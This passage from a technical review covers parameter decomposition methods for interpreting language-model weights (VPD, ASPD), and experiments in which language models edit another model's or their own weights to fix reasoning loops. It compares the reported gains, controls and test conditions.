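|---|---|---|---|---|
| By neuron | (3, 0) times (1, 0) | (1, 2) times (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| By output | (1, 0) times (3, 1) | (0, 1) times (0, 2) | 1 | 2 |

Both splits add up to the same matrix. Input A activates only neuron 1, and input B activates only neuron 2. The split by neuron therefore needs one part for each input, while the split by output needs both parts for B. Decomposition methods look for a split that needs as few parts as possible for each input. In a large model, the best parts may not match neurons, and there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

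The method has gone through three versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) used parts that each spanned the whole network, so every part took as much memory as the model. Stochastic parameter decomposition (later in 2025) introduced rank-one parts within single matrices, called subcomponents, and tested them by removing them at random. Researchers applied both mainly to toy models, though one group also used the stochastic method on a single layer of GPT-2 small.

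*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a small but complete language model, using a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The report, from the company Goodfire and collaborators, is dated April 2026 and appeared as a preprint in October.

### Causal importance and the five losses

For every token, a separate network estimates the causal importance of each subcomponent, a number g between 0 and 1. Zero means that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged. One means that the subcomponent has to stay. The program tests these estimates by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask

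m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.3 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.65. The program trains the subcomponents and the importance network together, with five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output when r is random | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same divergence when r is chosen to do the most damage | 0.5 |
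| Importance | The number of subcomponents that matter for each token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that matter for many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | The difference between each matrix and the sum of its subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

The coefficients partly compensate for differences in scale, so their sizes don't measure how much each loss matters. The remainder loss, for example, is computed from squared differences of about 0.0000024 per weight at the end of training, which corresponds to an error of about 0.0015 in a typical weight.

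The two reconstruction losses require that unimportant subcomponents be removable in any combination. If they only tested removing them all at once, the program could create one subcomponent for every training text, mark only that one as important, and reproduce every output. The result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The masks prevent this because they leave many subcomponents marked as unimportant partly switched on, and subcomponents created this way would then ruin the output.

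Random removal misses some of the worst combinations. Suppose 1,000 unimportant parts each shift a score by 0.01, half of them up and half down. With random masks, the shifts nearly cancel and typically leave a change of about 0.09. Removing only the 500 that push the score down would change it by 5. Training with the adversarial loss uses gradient ascent to find such combinations, adjusting r to increase the divergence. Decompositions trained without this loss could do worse than random guessing when parts were removed adversarially.

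The importance loss is the sum of g^p over all subcomponents. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss when p is 2 but 0.40 when p is 0.4, so as p falls, the program pushes small values to exactly zero.

This loss doesn't prevent one subcomponent from combining two unrelated jobs, because a subcomponent that matters for eight tokens gets the same penalty as two that matter for four tokens each. The frequency loss multiplies each subcomponent's total importance by log₂(1 + total importance). The penalty is then 8 × log₂ 9 = 25.4 for the single subcomponent and 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 = 18.6 for the pair, so the frequency loss favors separating the jobs.

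### A language model in ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million weights on general text, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but the decomposition used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these matter for a given token.

All the parts together reproduce the original model well, but the important ones alone reproduce it less well. The last column of the table shows how far into training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

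| Version | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents scaled down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An account that mentions only the important parts thus describes something closer to an early version of the model. The decomposition does even worse when an adversary chooses what to remove. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160 steps. The adversary had to use the same pattern of removals for a whole batch of texts, so it could not exploit chance features of a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but don't know how much to demand, because a perfect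 adversary could also break a valid decomposition by combining many small effects, as in the example with 1,000 parts.

Many of the parts respond to recognisable things. One in the second attention layer responds to the word "it", and another to words that mark a position in time, such as "December" and "2002". A part can also span several attention heads. In the same layer, one query part and one key part together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query parts hardly changed it.

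The number of subcomponents needed to explain one prediction depends heavily on the test. After an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket with a probability of 54.7%. A search that removed unimportant subcomponents found 14 that explained this prediction, but the explanation failed completely under adversarial removal. Under this stricter test, a similar but less confident prediction two tokens earlier, directly after "u", needed 162 subcomponents, so someone who relied on the short list would miss most of the computation.

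### Making every emoticon look surprised

Bushnaq and colleagues used the decomposition to edit the model by hand. They wanted it to put the letter "o" after any colon that begins an emoticon, making a surprised face. The edit could not apply to every colon, because colons also appear in ordinary sentences, lists and code.

They found six subcomponents in the third block's down-projection that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept the read direction v of one of them, number 2,359, and replaced its write direction u with

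u′ = −α × o / ‖o‖

where o is the direction that raises the score of "o" in the unembedding matrix and α sets the strength. The minus sign is there because this part's reading, v·x, is negative on emoticons. With α = 3 and a reading of −2, for instance, the part adds 6 units in the direction of "o". On a colon where the reading is 0.01, it subtracts only 0.03. The edit takes three lines.

```python
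with torch.no_grad():
    new_u = -3 * o / o.norm()
    W += torch.outer(new_u - u, v)
```

This is again a rank-one edit and can alter all 2.4 million weights of the matrix. The decomposition supplies the read direction, whereas ROME derives it from one subject's key. The other five emoticon parts remain, so the new output has to outweigh theirs.

The edit greatly increased the probability of "o" after the start of an emoticon. To measure side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated the KL divergence from the original model on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon position, and on all text where the subcomponent plays no part. They compared the edit with LoRAs for the same matrix, trained to predict "o" and leave predictions for the surrounding tokens unchanged.

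| LoRA training examples | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA better | Hand edit better |
| 947 | LoRA better | LoRA better |

Ordinary fine-tuning therefore worked better when it had enough examples. The hand edit has the advantage of needing no examples of emoticons, although the decomposition behind it needed a great deal of text. The edit is also easier to explain, because one part reads a known signal and writes a known letter.

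The test measures the probability of "o" only at positions where subcomponent 2,359 is active, so it would not detect emoticons that don't activate this subcomponent. The LoRAs' training examples came from the same positions. Testing on a list of emoticons compiled without the decomposition would show whether the edit covers all of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated parts. They also used the first editing method they tried. The new output passes through one more layer before the model predicts a token, and a direction that doesn't disturb that layer might have fewer side effects.

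### Tying parts to features in the activations

VPD evaluates a part mainly by its effect on the model's final output, which becomes less informative in a model with many layers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, preprint, September 2026) proposes a more local method called ASPD. Like a sparse autoencoder, ASPD learns features of the residual stream, and it pairs each feature with one rank-one part of a matrix. The part is on when its feature is active and off otherwise. Training mainly aims to reconstruct the activations from the features and the matrix's output from the parts that are on, about 32 per token.

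They tested whether removing selected parts changes only the intended feature. The test covers one matrix in each of three models, with these steps:

1. Train a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and pick one of its features as the target.
2. Estimate which parts of the matrix affect that feature most, and subtract between 1 and 50 of them from the weights.
3. Run a million tokens and divide the change in the target feature by the change in the other features.
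4. Divide this localisation score by the score for removing the same number of random parts.

A final ratio of 1 means the chosen edit is no more precise than a random one. The table gives averages over 50 targets. It also includes a transcoder, a wide sparse layer trained to imitate part of a network. Cao and colleagues adapted the transcoder to decompose matrices.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
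|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

When Cao and colleagues edited several features at once in Qwen3-8B, ASPD's ratio rose to 11.1, while VPD's was 0.8. Adding a local reconstruction loss to VPD did not help much.

The ratios exaggerate ASPD's lead over the transcoder in Qwen3-8B. Before division by the random-edit scores, ASPD and the transcoder scored almost the same (0.053 and 0.050). The difference in the ratios comes from the random edits, which scored about 0.008 with ASPD and 0.020 with the transcoder, as calculated from the ratios. VPD's chosen edits scored 0.020, so ASPD's were still more than twice as precise. Even a score of 0.053 means that the target feature changed only about a twentieth as much as the other features.

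The comparison may also favour ASPD. The autoencoder that supplies the targets is separate, but it uses the same kind of sparse training as ASPD's own features. VPD was designed for whole models, and here it had to decompose single matrices with a smaller importance network than the original. These results come from one team's implementation, and independent tests on the same models would be more convincing.

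Unlike VPD, ASPD has no losses that make the parts add up to the original matrix and survive removal in any combination. Cao and colleagues left these losses out because they had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. ASPD's parts therefore only have to reproduce what the matrix does on typical text, so they could miss a computation in the weights that the training text rarely involves.

### Computing needs

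Using a finished decomposition requires only modest hardware. Bushnaq and colleagues have published their code and checkpoints, and a model with 67 million weights takes up 0.27 GB at 32 bits per weight, so the emoticon edit should run on any recent laptop.

Producing the decomposition requires training the network that estimates importance. By its published dimensions, this network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The subcomponents add another 121 million numbers. Training them all at 16 bytes per number takes about 10.6 GB before activations, which a graphics card with 24 GB could hold. The training used 13 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the importance network alone would take about ten days to train on a card that sustains 50 trillion operations per second.

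ASPD extends to larger models, but mostly one matrix at a time. The largest model that Cao and colleagues decomposed completely is GPT-2 small, whose 72 matrices they split into 442,368 parts on four graphics processors. In Qwen3-8B, they decomposed a single attention matrix of 16.8 million weights into 36,864 parts. These parts contain about 302 million numbers, 18 times as many as the matrix, so they can only be easier to read because few of them are active at once.

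### Choosing and naming the parts

The two splits of the small matrix fit the weights equally well, so we can choose between them only by preferring fewer active parts. In a real decomposition, that choice depends on the losses. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they have no general measure of how simple a part is and that their penalties may not be the best ones. A different frequency penalty could divide the weights differently.

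One result suggests the boundaries between VPD's subcomponents are not arbitrary. Given between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 each time, not counting those that were almost never active. Transcoders used nearly all the parts available, splitting broad features into ever narrower ones. VPD's stable count makes it less likely that the method creates extra parts just because they are available, although two runs could produce the same number of parts and still divide the network differently. ASPD fixes the number of parts in advance and ties each to a learned feature, so it may have the same problem as transcoders.

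A mechanism can also involve several matrices, so researchers have to decide which subcomponents belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to matter for the same tokens, using a setting they did not tune carefully to control how readily the program merges them. The grouping only compares importance at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different positions in a text.

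Naming the parts is a separate judgement. Gao and colleagues named their nodes by hand and checked the names by changing activations. For VPD, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a label of about eight words for each of 10,000 subcomponents, based on up to 30 short excerpts and token statistics. It missed that two of the subcomponents respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text. The researchers could not make sense of one subcomponent in the angle-bracket computation.

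Both decomposition papers measure readability with an intruder test, in which a language model sees several excerpts, all but one of which activate a part, and has to pick out the exception. With five excerpts, guessing is right 20% of the time. In Cao and colleagues' tests, ASPD scored 57% to 68% on the three models and VPD scored 20% to 37%. Bushnaq and colleagues found VPD about as readable as transcoders with the usual training, but only after they ignored importances below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried the same cutoff, and VPD stayed near chance on the two larger models. The test measures whether the excerpts look alike to the language model, which is weaker evidence than showing that the part does what its label says.

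Deleting a part tests its label more directly. A model should continue "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to" with "Ana". Earlier researchers had found a head in GPT-2 small that helps by suppressing the repeated name. Cao and colleagues identified one query part and one key part in that head and subtracted both from the weights. The head's attention to the repeated name fell sharply, as expected from the parts' labels. Other parts were less specific. One responds to the token after any name, although the computation needs the token after one particular name, and several similar parts remain only partly explained.

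## Editing a small model to stop its reasoning loops

People chose what to change in the edits described so far. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post about an experiment in which a language model chose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, about 0.016% of the total, without computing any gradients. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

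In weight-space programming, a language model uses its own reasoning and code to read and change another network's weights. Within weeks, other researchers had repeated the experiment, found quite different edits for the same fault, and questioned what the gain means. Almost all of this work is in preprints that have not been peer reviewed. The evidence that the edit removed a fault is much stronger than the evidence that it gave the model new ability or that Astra understood the weights.

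### How Astra found the fault

Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode, it usually gets stuck repeating phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it reaches the token limit. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives the limit as 32,768 tokens and states that 85 of the first 96 answers reached it. On MATH-500, 93% of the original model's answers reached the limit.

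Astra worked in a Python session where it could read and overwrite the model's weights. It could also run up to 50 rounds in which the model answered practice problems from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K. Each round produces complete answers and so takes a great many forward passes in the usual sense, though accounts of the experiment call the round itself a "forward pass". *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiment with rounds of 64 problems, each of which can use up to 64 × 32,768 ≈ 2.1 million tokens. According to the Russian business site Инк, Astra's successful session took about 20.3 hours.

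*Tree-Ising* (2026) describes how Astra found a direction in the residual stream that stays active while the model loops, traced it to the down-projections of layers 15 and 19 (counting from zero), and changed 64 columns in each. *Tree-Ising* also tests its own repair, which scores every MLP by how much it writes along the loop direction and selects the same two layers. This agreement supports Astra's choice of layers for that direction, but it doesn't show that the direction causes the loops.

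### What the edit changes

Syed compared the published checkpoint with the original and found that only these two matrices differ. In the 64 edited columns of each, the change is

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

where u is a vector of length 1 in the residual stream. The product uᵀW measures how far each of the 64 neurons writes along u. Subtracting it once would remove that part of the neuron's output. Subtracting it six times reverses the part and makes it five times as large. With u = (1, 0), for example, a neuron with the output weights (2, 3) ends up with (−10, 3). Some accounts call the edit a removal or a weakening of the loop signal, which understates it.

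Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 positions. After rounding to bfloat16, 130,188 of them differ from the original. The edit to each matrix is rank-one, and its effect is stronger on looping text but still substantial on text in which the model finishes its reasoning. On looping text, the 64 neurons in layer 15 write 0.098 along u on average, so the edit shifts the stream by −6 × 0.098 = −0.59. On text in which the model finishes its reasoning, they write 0.063 and the shift is −0.38.

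Anyone who downloads both checkpoints can recover u from the difference and try other strengths. In the following code, `base` and `edited` are the two versions of one matrix.

```python
D = (edited - base).float()
cols = D.abs().sum(0).nonzero().squeeze()
u = torch.linalg.svd(D[:, cols], full_matrices=False).U[:, 0]

def edit(strength):
    W = base.float().clone()
    W[:, cols] -= strength * torch.outer(u, u @ W[:, cols])
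    return W
```

A strength of 1 removes the direction, and a strength of 6 restores Astra's edit, apart from rounding. If a strength of 1 doesn't reduce the loops, stopping them requires reversing the signal rather than only removing it. An edit of the same size along a random direction would serve as the control.

### Gains on other tests, and none on Gemma

After the edit, the share of MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. Scores rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, which tests instruction-following. The IFEval gain suggests that endless reasoning had been spoiling answers on every test, rather than that Astra had taught the model mathematics.

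Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra Google's Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that a small edit could remove. That is plausible, but Gemma also has only about a third as many weights as the Qwen model and may be too weak at mathematics for any edit of this kind to help.

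### The repaired car

The post also describes the repair of a small network that controls a car in Kinetix, a simulated world. The car drove into a ramp and stalled. Kundu reports that Astra changed about 6,000 of the network's 171,664 weights (3.5%) in a single reply, and that the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

Astra had only one attempt, so trial and error cannot explain this success. In that respect, the car result is better evidence than the Qwen result that a language model can work out an edit from the weights. But the car task is also much easier, because a controller's inputs and outputs have known physical meanings and a short rule may be enough to solve the problem. The dimensions of a language model's residual stream are unlabeled, and there is no short rule for mathematical reasoning.

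Kundu's own version of this test suggests that an editor can repair a network without finding out why it failed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 repaired two failing controllers with one edit each. The first, which had to drive a car out of a valley in the standard MountainCar exercise, went from a 0% success rate to 100%. The second, which had to land a spacecraft in LunarLander, went from 0% to 85.6%. After the edits, both networks carried out textbook controllers. The usual rule for MountainCar is to push in the direction the car is already moving, so that it builds up speed. An editor that knows this rule can write it over the faulty weights.

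### One neuron in the last block

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 searches on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with Astra as the editor. Each search had 50 requests. In the main mathematics search, Astra used 32 requests to have the model write answers and 18 to examine its activations and token probabilities on fixed text. Astra could edit any weights inside the transformer blocks, but not the embeddings, the final normalisation or the output layer.

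After this search, Astra changed the output weights of only one neuron. It changed 1,023 of the 1,024 weights in column 507 of the down-projection in layer 23, the last block. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 8.35% to 37.80%.

Hu and colleagues then repeated the search twice. Both reruns led to the same matrix but produced different edits. One made a rank-one edit that changed 1,037,572 weights and gained 5.00 points. The other changed 1,981,083 weights and gained 27.30 points. The model, editor and task were the same in all three runs, so the result depends heavily on luck in the search.

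### A constant added in the first layers

Syed also included a comparison with ordinary gradient training, which the MIT post and Hu and colleagues did not. To make the training data, Syed had the model answer the MATH training problems with thinking mode off, kept the correct answers, and rewrote them as reasoning that comes to an end. Training on 50 of these examples worked about as well as training on all 7,111.

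With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model scored 15.4% on MATH-500. Training the 140 weights with the largest gradients raised this to 39.0%, training 1,398 raised it to 42.9%, and training 139,750 raised it to 45.5%. When Syed instead trained 1,398 weights in random positions, the score was only 16.3%, so the choice of weights matters at that size. With 139,750 weights in random positions, slightly more than in Astra's edit, the score reached 43.4%. An edit of 0.016% is therefore large enough to fix this fault almost anywhere in the network once training sets the values.

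In each edit, most of the weights selected by the gradient were in the same four columns of the linear attention's output matrices in layers 0, 1 and 2. These columns contain 113 of the 140 weights, 380 of the weights in a 500-weight edit, and 888 of the 1,398. Each column multiplies an activation that hardly varies from token to token. The activation in layer 2 averages −2.688 with a standard deviation of 0.067, so raising a weight in its column by 0.01 adds about −0.027 to one dimension of the stream at every token, whatever the text. The model's linear layers have no bias terms, and these columns apparently came to act as one during training.

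To check this, Syed trained the four columns alone and then imitated the result by adding one fixed vector in each of the three layers, without changing any weights. On 96 problems, the original model scored 11.5%, the edited model 42.7%, and the original with the added vectors 45.8%. The vectors matched the edit's accuracy, but the model finished fewer answers with them (57) than after the edit (69).

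The constant doesn't fully explain the effect of the larger edits. Syed split the 1,398-weight edit in two, and the model scored about 33% with only the 510 weights outside the four columns changed and about 25% with only the 888 inside them changed. It finished about 65 of the 500 answers with either part alone and about 340 with both, so the push seems to work only above a certain strength.

The added constant also does more than make the model stop reasoning. Syed took reasoning that the edited model had finished and measured how likely the original model was to end it at the same points. The median probability was 88%. The original model could apparently already end finished reasoning, but its loops kept it from reaching that point.

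The gradient edits tend to produce shorter correct answers than Astra's edit. Under the MIT settings, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and the 1,398-weight gradient edit scored 45.7%. When only answers of up to 4,096 tokens count, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and the gradient edit 39.5%. Syed then combined Astra's edit with the 139,750-weight edit at half strength. The combination scored 62.2% and used about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. Syed chose the strength from three values on MATH-500 itself, which may have raised the score slightly, but the weakest setting also beat Astra's edit by 7.7 points.

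### A change in sampling temperature

Kundu gave Claude the original task, with the same small model and tests. After 50 rounds of practice problems, Claude's edit raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1%, and even a search of 10 rounds reached 51.4%. GSM8K scores rose from 11.6% to 68.2% and IFEval scores from 22.2% to 54.2%. Claude's edits did not help on Gemma either, where the score changed by −0.8 points (95% interval −1.9 to +0.2).

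Claude did not change layers 15 and 19. It made all its edits at the output, where it scaled the final normalisation and changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. The scaling has the same effect as a higher sampling temperature, because the program divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If an edit multiplies all scores by 0.6, the edited model at a temperature of 0.6 behaves as the original would at 1.

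A higher temperature makes exact repetition less likely. Suppose that, at every step of a loop, the repeated token scores 2 points higher than its only alternative. At a temperature of 0.6, the model picks the repeated token 96.6% of the time and has a 17% chance of copying a 50-token passage exactly. At a temperature of 1, it picks the repeated token 88.1% of the time, and the chance of an exact copy falls to 0.2%.

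Kundu tested the scaling by itself, and it raised the MATH-500 score to between 20.9% and 22.1%. It accounted for about a third of the total gain in mathematics and nearly all of the gain on IFEval. A user could get this part of the improvement by changing one setting in a chat program.

None of this shows that Astra's edit works through temperature, because that edit reverses a signal in the middle of the network. But it does mean that any claim to have repaired loops needs a control for temperature. Hu and colleagues' rules exclude Claude's edit. Still, only the final normalisation and the output layer come after the last block, so changing one of that block's columns can shift token scores almost directly.

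### Comparing the edits

The table lists the edits with their scores on MATH-500. The first row gives the figures from the MIT post.

| Editor and tester | Weights changed | Place | Method | Before and after | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, MIT | 131,072 | Down-projections, layers 15 and 19 | 50 rounds, no gradients | 7.9% → 48.1% | 32,768 tokens; unfinished answers can count |
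| The same edit, Syed | 131,072 | The same | The same | 15.4% → 18.9% | 4,096 tokens |
| Astra, Hu and colleagues | 1,023 | Down-projection, layer 23 | 50 requests, no gradients | 8.35% → 37.80% | Held-out problems |
| Astra, first rerun | 1,037,572 | The same | The same | gain of 5.00 points | The same |
| Astra, second rerun | 1,981,083 | The same | The same | gain of 27.30 points | The same |
| Syed | 140 | Mostly linear attention, layers 0–2 | Gradient training | 15.4% → 39.0% | 4,096 tokens |
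| Syed | 1,398 | Mostly linear attention, layers 0–2 | Gradient training | 15.4% → 42.9% | 4,096 tokens |
| Claude, Kundu | – | Final normalisation and token scores | 50 rounds, no gradients | 6.7% → 58.1% | MIT settings |
| Scaling alone, Kundu | – | Final normalisation | Control | 6.7% → 20.9–22.1% | MIT settings |

The scores can't be used to rank the edits, because the test conditions affect them as much as the edits do. Astra's edit looks nearly useless with a limit of 4,096 tokens and very good with 32,768. Even the original model scores 15.4% at the short limit and 7.9% at the long one, although more room should not make it worse. The MIT settings include a presence penalty, which makes the model less likely to repeat any token it has already used. This may hurt arithmetic, which has to reuse digits, but nobody has isolated the penalty's effect in these comparisons.

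Grading also differs. Under the MIT score, an answer is correct if the last result the model marked as final is right, even if the reasoning never ends. By that rule, Takehi and colleagues obtained 48.1% and later 51.0% from their edit, while Syed obtained 55.7% from the same checkpoint. Syed's 52.1% counts only finished answers. A gap of about five points between two papers is therefore too small to mean much. Syed's tests of several edits under the same settings are a better basis for comparison.

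Repeating such a test at home with Astra's edit takes about 30 hours at 100 tokens per second, unless the software processes several problems at once. An answer averages about 22,000 tokens, so one answer to each of the 500 problems comes to about 11 million. The test with a 4,096-token limit needs at most about 2 million tokens and is enough to check the gradient edits, but it would not show most of the effect of Astra's edit.

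### Repair or new ability

Turning thinking mode off gives most of the gain without any edit. In Syed's tests, the original model scores 41.0% on MATH-500 and 55.5% on GSM8K with thinking off. With thinking on, the model with Astra's edit scored 48.1% and 67.1%. The settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but about four fifths of the improvement on each test only recovers accuracy lost to loops in thinking mode. Takehi and colleagues similarly write that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out".

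The transfer between tasks fits this account. Hu and colleagues made one edit for mathematics and another for SciBench, a test of scientific calculation. The model scored 21.48% on SciBench with the mathematics edit and 18.49% with the SciBench edit, which makes sense if both edits remove the same obstacle. The gains were small or absent where that obstacle was not the main problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the small model went from 25.25%, about the level of guessing, to 29.67%. On SciCode, a programming test, it stayed at zero.

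Some of the improvement goes beyond the 41.0% that the model scores with thinking off. At the full token limit in Syed's test, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and the combined edit scored 62.2%. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning itself. When the model with that edit finishes its reasoning, it is right 76.8% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the 1,398-weight edit. But it finishes only 67.8% of its answers, compared with 87.6% for the other model, and the answers it finishes may be mostly to easier problems.

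A fairer test would give the original model many attempts at every problem. If it solves a problem once in 50 attempts and the edited model solves it every time, the edit has made an existing ability reliable. Only problems that the edited model solves and the original never does would be evidence of a new ability, and the strength of that evidence would depend on the number of attempts.

Weight edits can also make a model perform a task without examples in its prompt. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave four language models examples of a task and asked them to edit a weaker model to do it without the examples. In most runs, the editing model measured how the examples shift the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and wrote that shift into the weights. The edited models did about as well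 as fine-tuned models and models with the examples in the prompt, but they did worse when the wording changed.

That does more than remove a fault, because the model now does something by default that it previously did only when prompted. It is still not strictly a new skill, since the unedited model could already do the task from examples, and the editor copied the activation that made it do so. The comparison with fine-tuning also has limits. Once Skianis and Likas counted unfinished runs, one of the four editors fell below fine-tuning, and when the editors could use only the given examples, only the strongest one kept up.

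### Search or understanding

An editor that tries enough changes and keeps the best can improve a score without understanding the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises this objection to reports of successful edits. Its experiments involve reading a network without running it, a different task from repairing Qwen, but the objection applies to any editor that can test its edits.

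Astra's three searches with Hu and colleagues are consistent with the objection, because the edits it found varied in quality. If Astra had understood the cause of the loops, it would presumably have found equally good edits each time. Astra and Claude also edited quite different parts of the network, but this is weaker evidence because a fault can have several remedies. In Astra's favour, 50 rounds are far too few for blind trial and error among 0.8 billion weights, so the measurements must have narrowed the search. It was also sensible to look for a direction that is more active during loops.

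In *Self-WSP* (2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B proposes edits to its own weights. A program applies each edit to a copy of the model and keeps it only if the copy solves enough additional practice problems across two batches and does no worse on either batch. The paper reports statistically significant gains. A model this weak is unlikely to understand its own weights deeply, so rejecting bad edits probably accounts for much of the improvement.

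Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved in the MIT work, offers another explanation in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. He thinks Astra can probably do this only because its training included similar earlier experiments by people. Researchers had changed models' behaviour by removing single directions before, but human engineers also learn their methods from earlier work. Even with a known method, Astra had to measure the right direction in a model for which nobody had published it.

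In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) replaces the language-model editor with a fixed procedure that also uses only forward passes. The procedure measures activations, picks from a short list of mathematical operations, and keeps an edit only if it passes a test on separate problems.

For models that reason too long, the procedure changes the output-layer row w that gives the score of the end-of-reasoning marker. It collects hidden states from eight practice answers and calculates a direction d that separates long, repetitive endings from normal reasoning. The new row is w + γd, where γ sets the strength of the edit. The calculation makes d perpendicular to the average states of normal reasoning, so that the edit affects normal reasoning as little as possible. For example, if a normal state is (1, 0) and a looping one is (1, 2), d can be (0, 1). With γ =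 3, the marker's score then rises by 6 in the looping state and stays the same in the normal one.

Yao calculated such an edit from mathematics problems for a DeepSeek reasoning model with eight billion weights. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the edited model solved 84.2% of HumanEval's programming tasks, 14.6 percentage points more than forcing the model to stop thinking in time to answer achieved. That was the best result from the five subsets of data Yao tried. Only three subsets led to edits that passed the procedure's own test, and those three averaged 75.4%.

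Yao also compared ways of choosing the right operation for a fault. The fixed procedure chose correctly in 83.3% of cases and a language model with 27 billion weights in 33.3%. These percentages could come from as few as six cases, and the language model was far weaker than Astra. Yao designed the procedure after the MIT post had described the loops, so its list of operations already included a remedy for them. The results are good evidence that choosing an operation for a known fault doesn't require a language model. They are weaker evidence about faults that nobody has described yet, because a person or a model first has to read the failed answers and form a hypothesis.

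*WeightBench* (2026) tests how well language models can edit neural network weights under fixed limits on computing and on the number of weights changed, which leave less room for trial and error. The models could write working controllers from scratch, as in the MIT post, but lacked the precision to repair specific problems or compress large language models without serious damage elsewhere. Compared with these results, the success with Qwen3.5-0.8B is unusual, in good part because a single change can remove most of the fault.

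### Searches that kept no edit

Larger models have fewer faults of this kind. In the 16 searches by Hu and colleagues, Astra kept the original weights in four of the seven on Qwen3.5-9B and two of the nine on the 0.8B model. The larger model already scored 97.70% on MATH-500, which left almost nothing to gain.

In the mathematics search on the 9B model, the best candidate raised accuracy on the practice problems from 54.69% to 84.38% but lowered the MATH-500 score by 0.35 points. The practice gain may have been chance, since the search tested many candidates, and Astra was right to reject this one.

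The three edits Astra kept for the 9B model raised its scores by 1.85 points on IFEval, 3.03 on SciBench and 1.54 on SciCode. The SciCode gain would correspond to solving two problems instead of one in a set of 65.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let models of the Qwen3.5 family edit themselves. The smallest, with two billion weights, made no edits. The 4B model withdrew its edits after producing versions of itself that solved nothing. The 9B model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

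Only the 27B model improved. Fan and colleagues tested each of its edits once on reserved practice problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions, it withdrew five edits. Two of the three it submitted brought significant gains in accuracy on 490 new problems, from 57.2% to 61.3% and 63.8%. According to the abstract, accuracy "only rises" over eight sessions. This is true of the model in use but could mislead, because every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another, and accuracy stays the same whenever the model withdraws an edit.

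The rules for these sessions excluded the shortcut Claude had used. The model could not edit the final normalisation or the output layer, or rescale a whole matrix, so a change of temperature cannot explain the gain. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the best edit, so it still worked partly by reducing the same fault as in the small model. On one of the new problems, the original 27B model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the token limit, while the edited model answered correctly.

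## Reading what a network does from its weights

The MIT post that described the Qwen3.5-0.8B edit also reported reading tests, in which a language model receives only a network's weights, printed as text, and has to work out what the network does. Trial and error cannot explain success in such a test, because the model has only the weights to work from. In the simplest test, the answer is the name of a game.

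### Naming a game from 17,000 numbers

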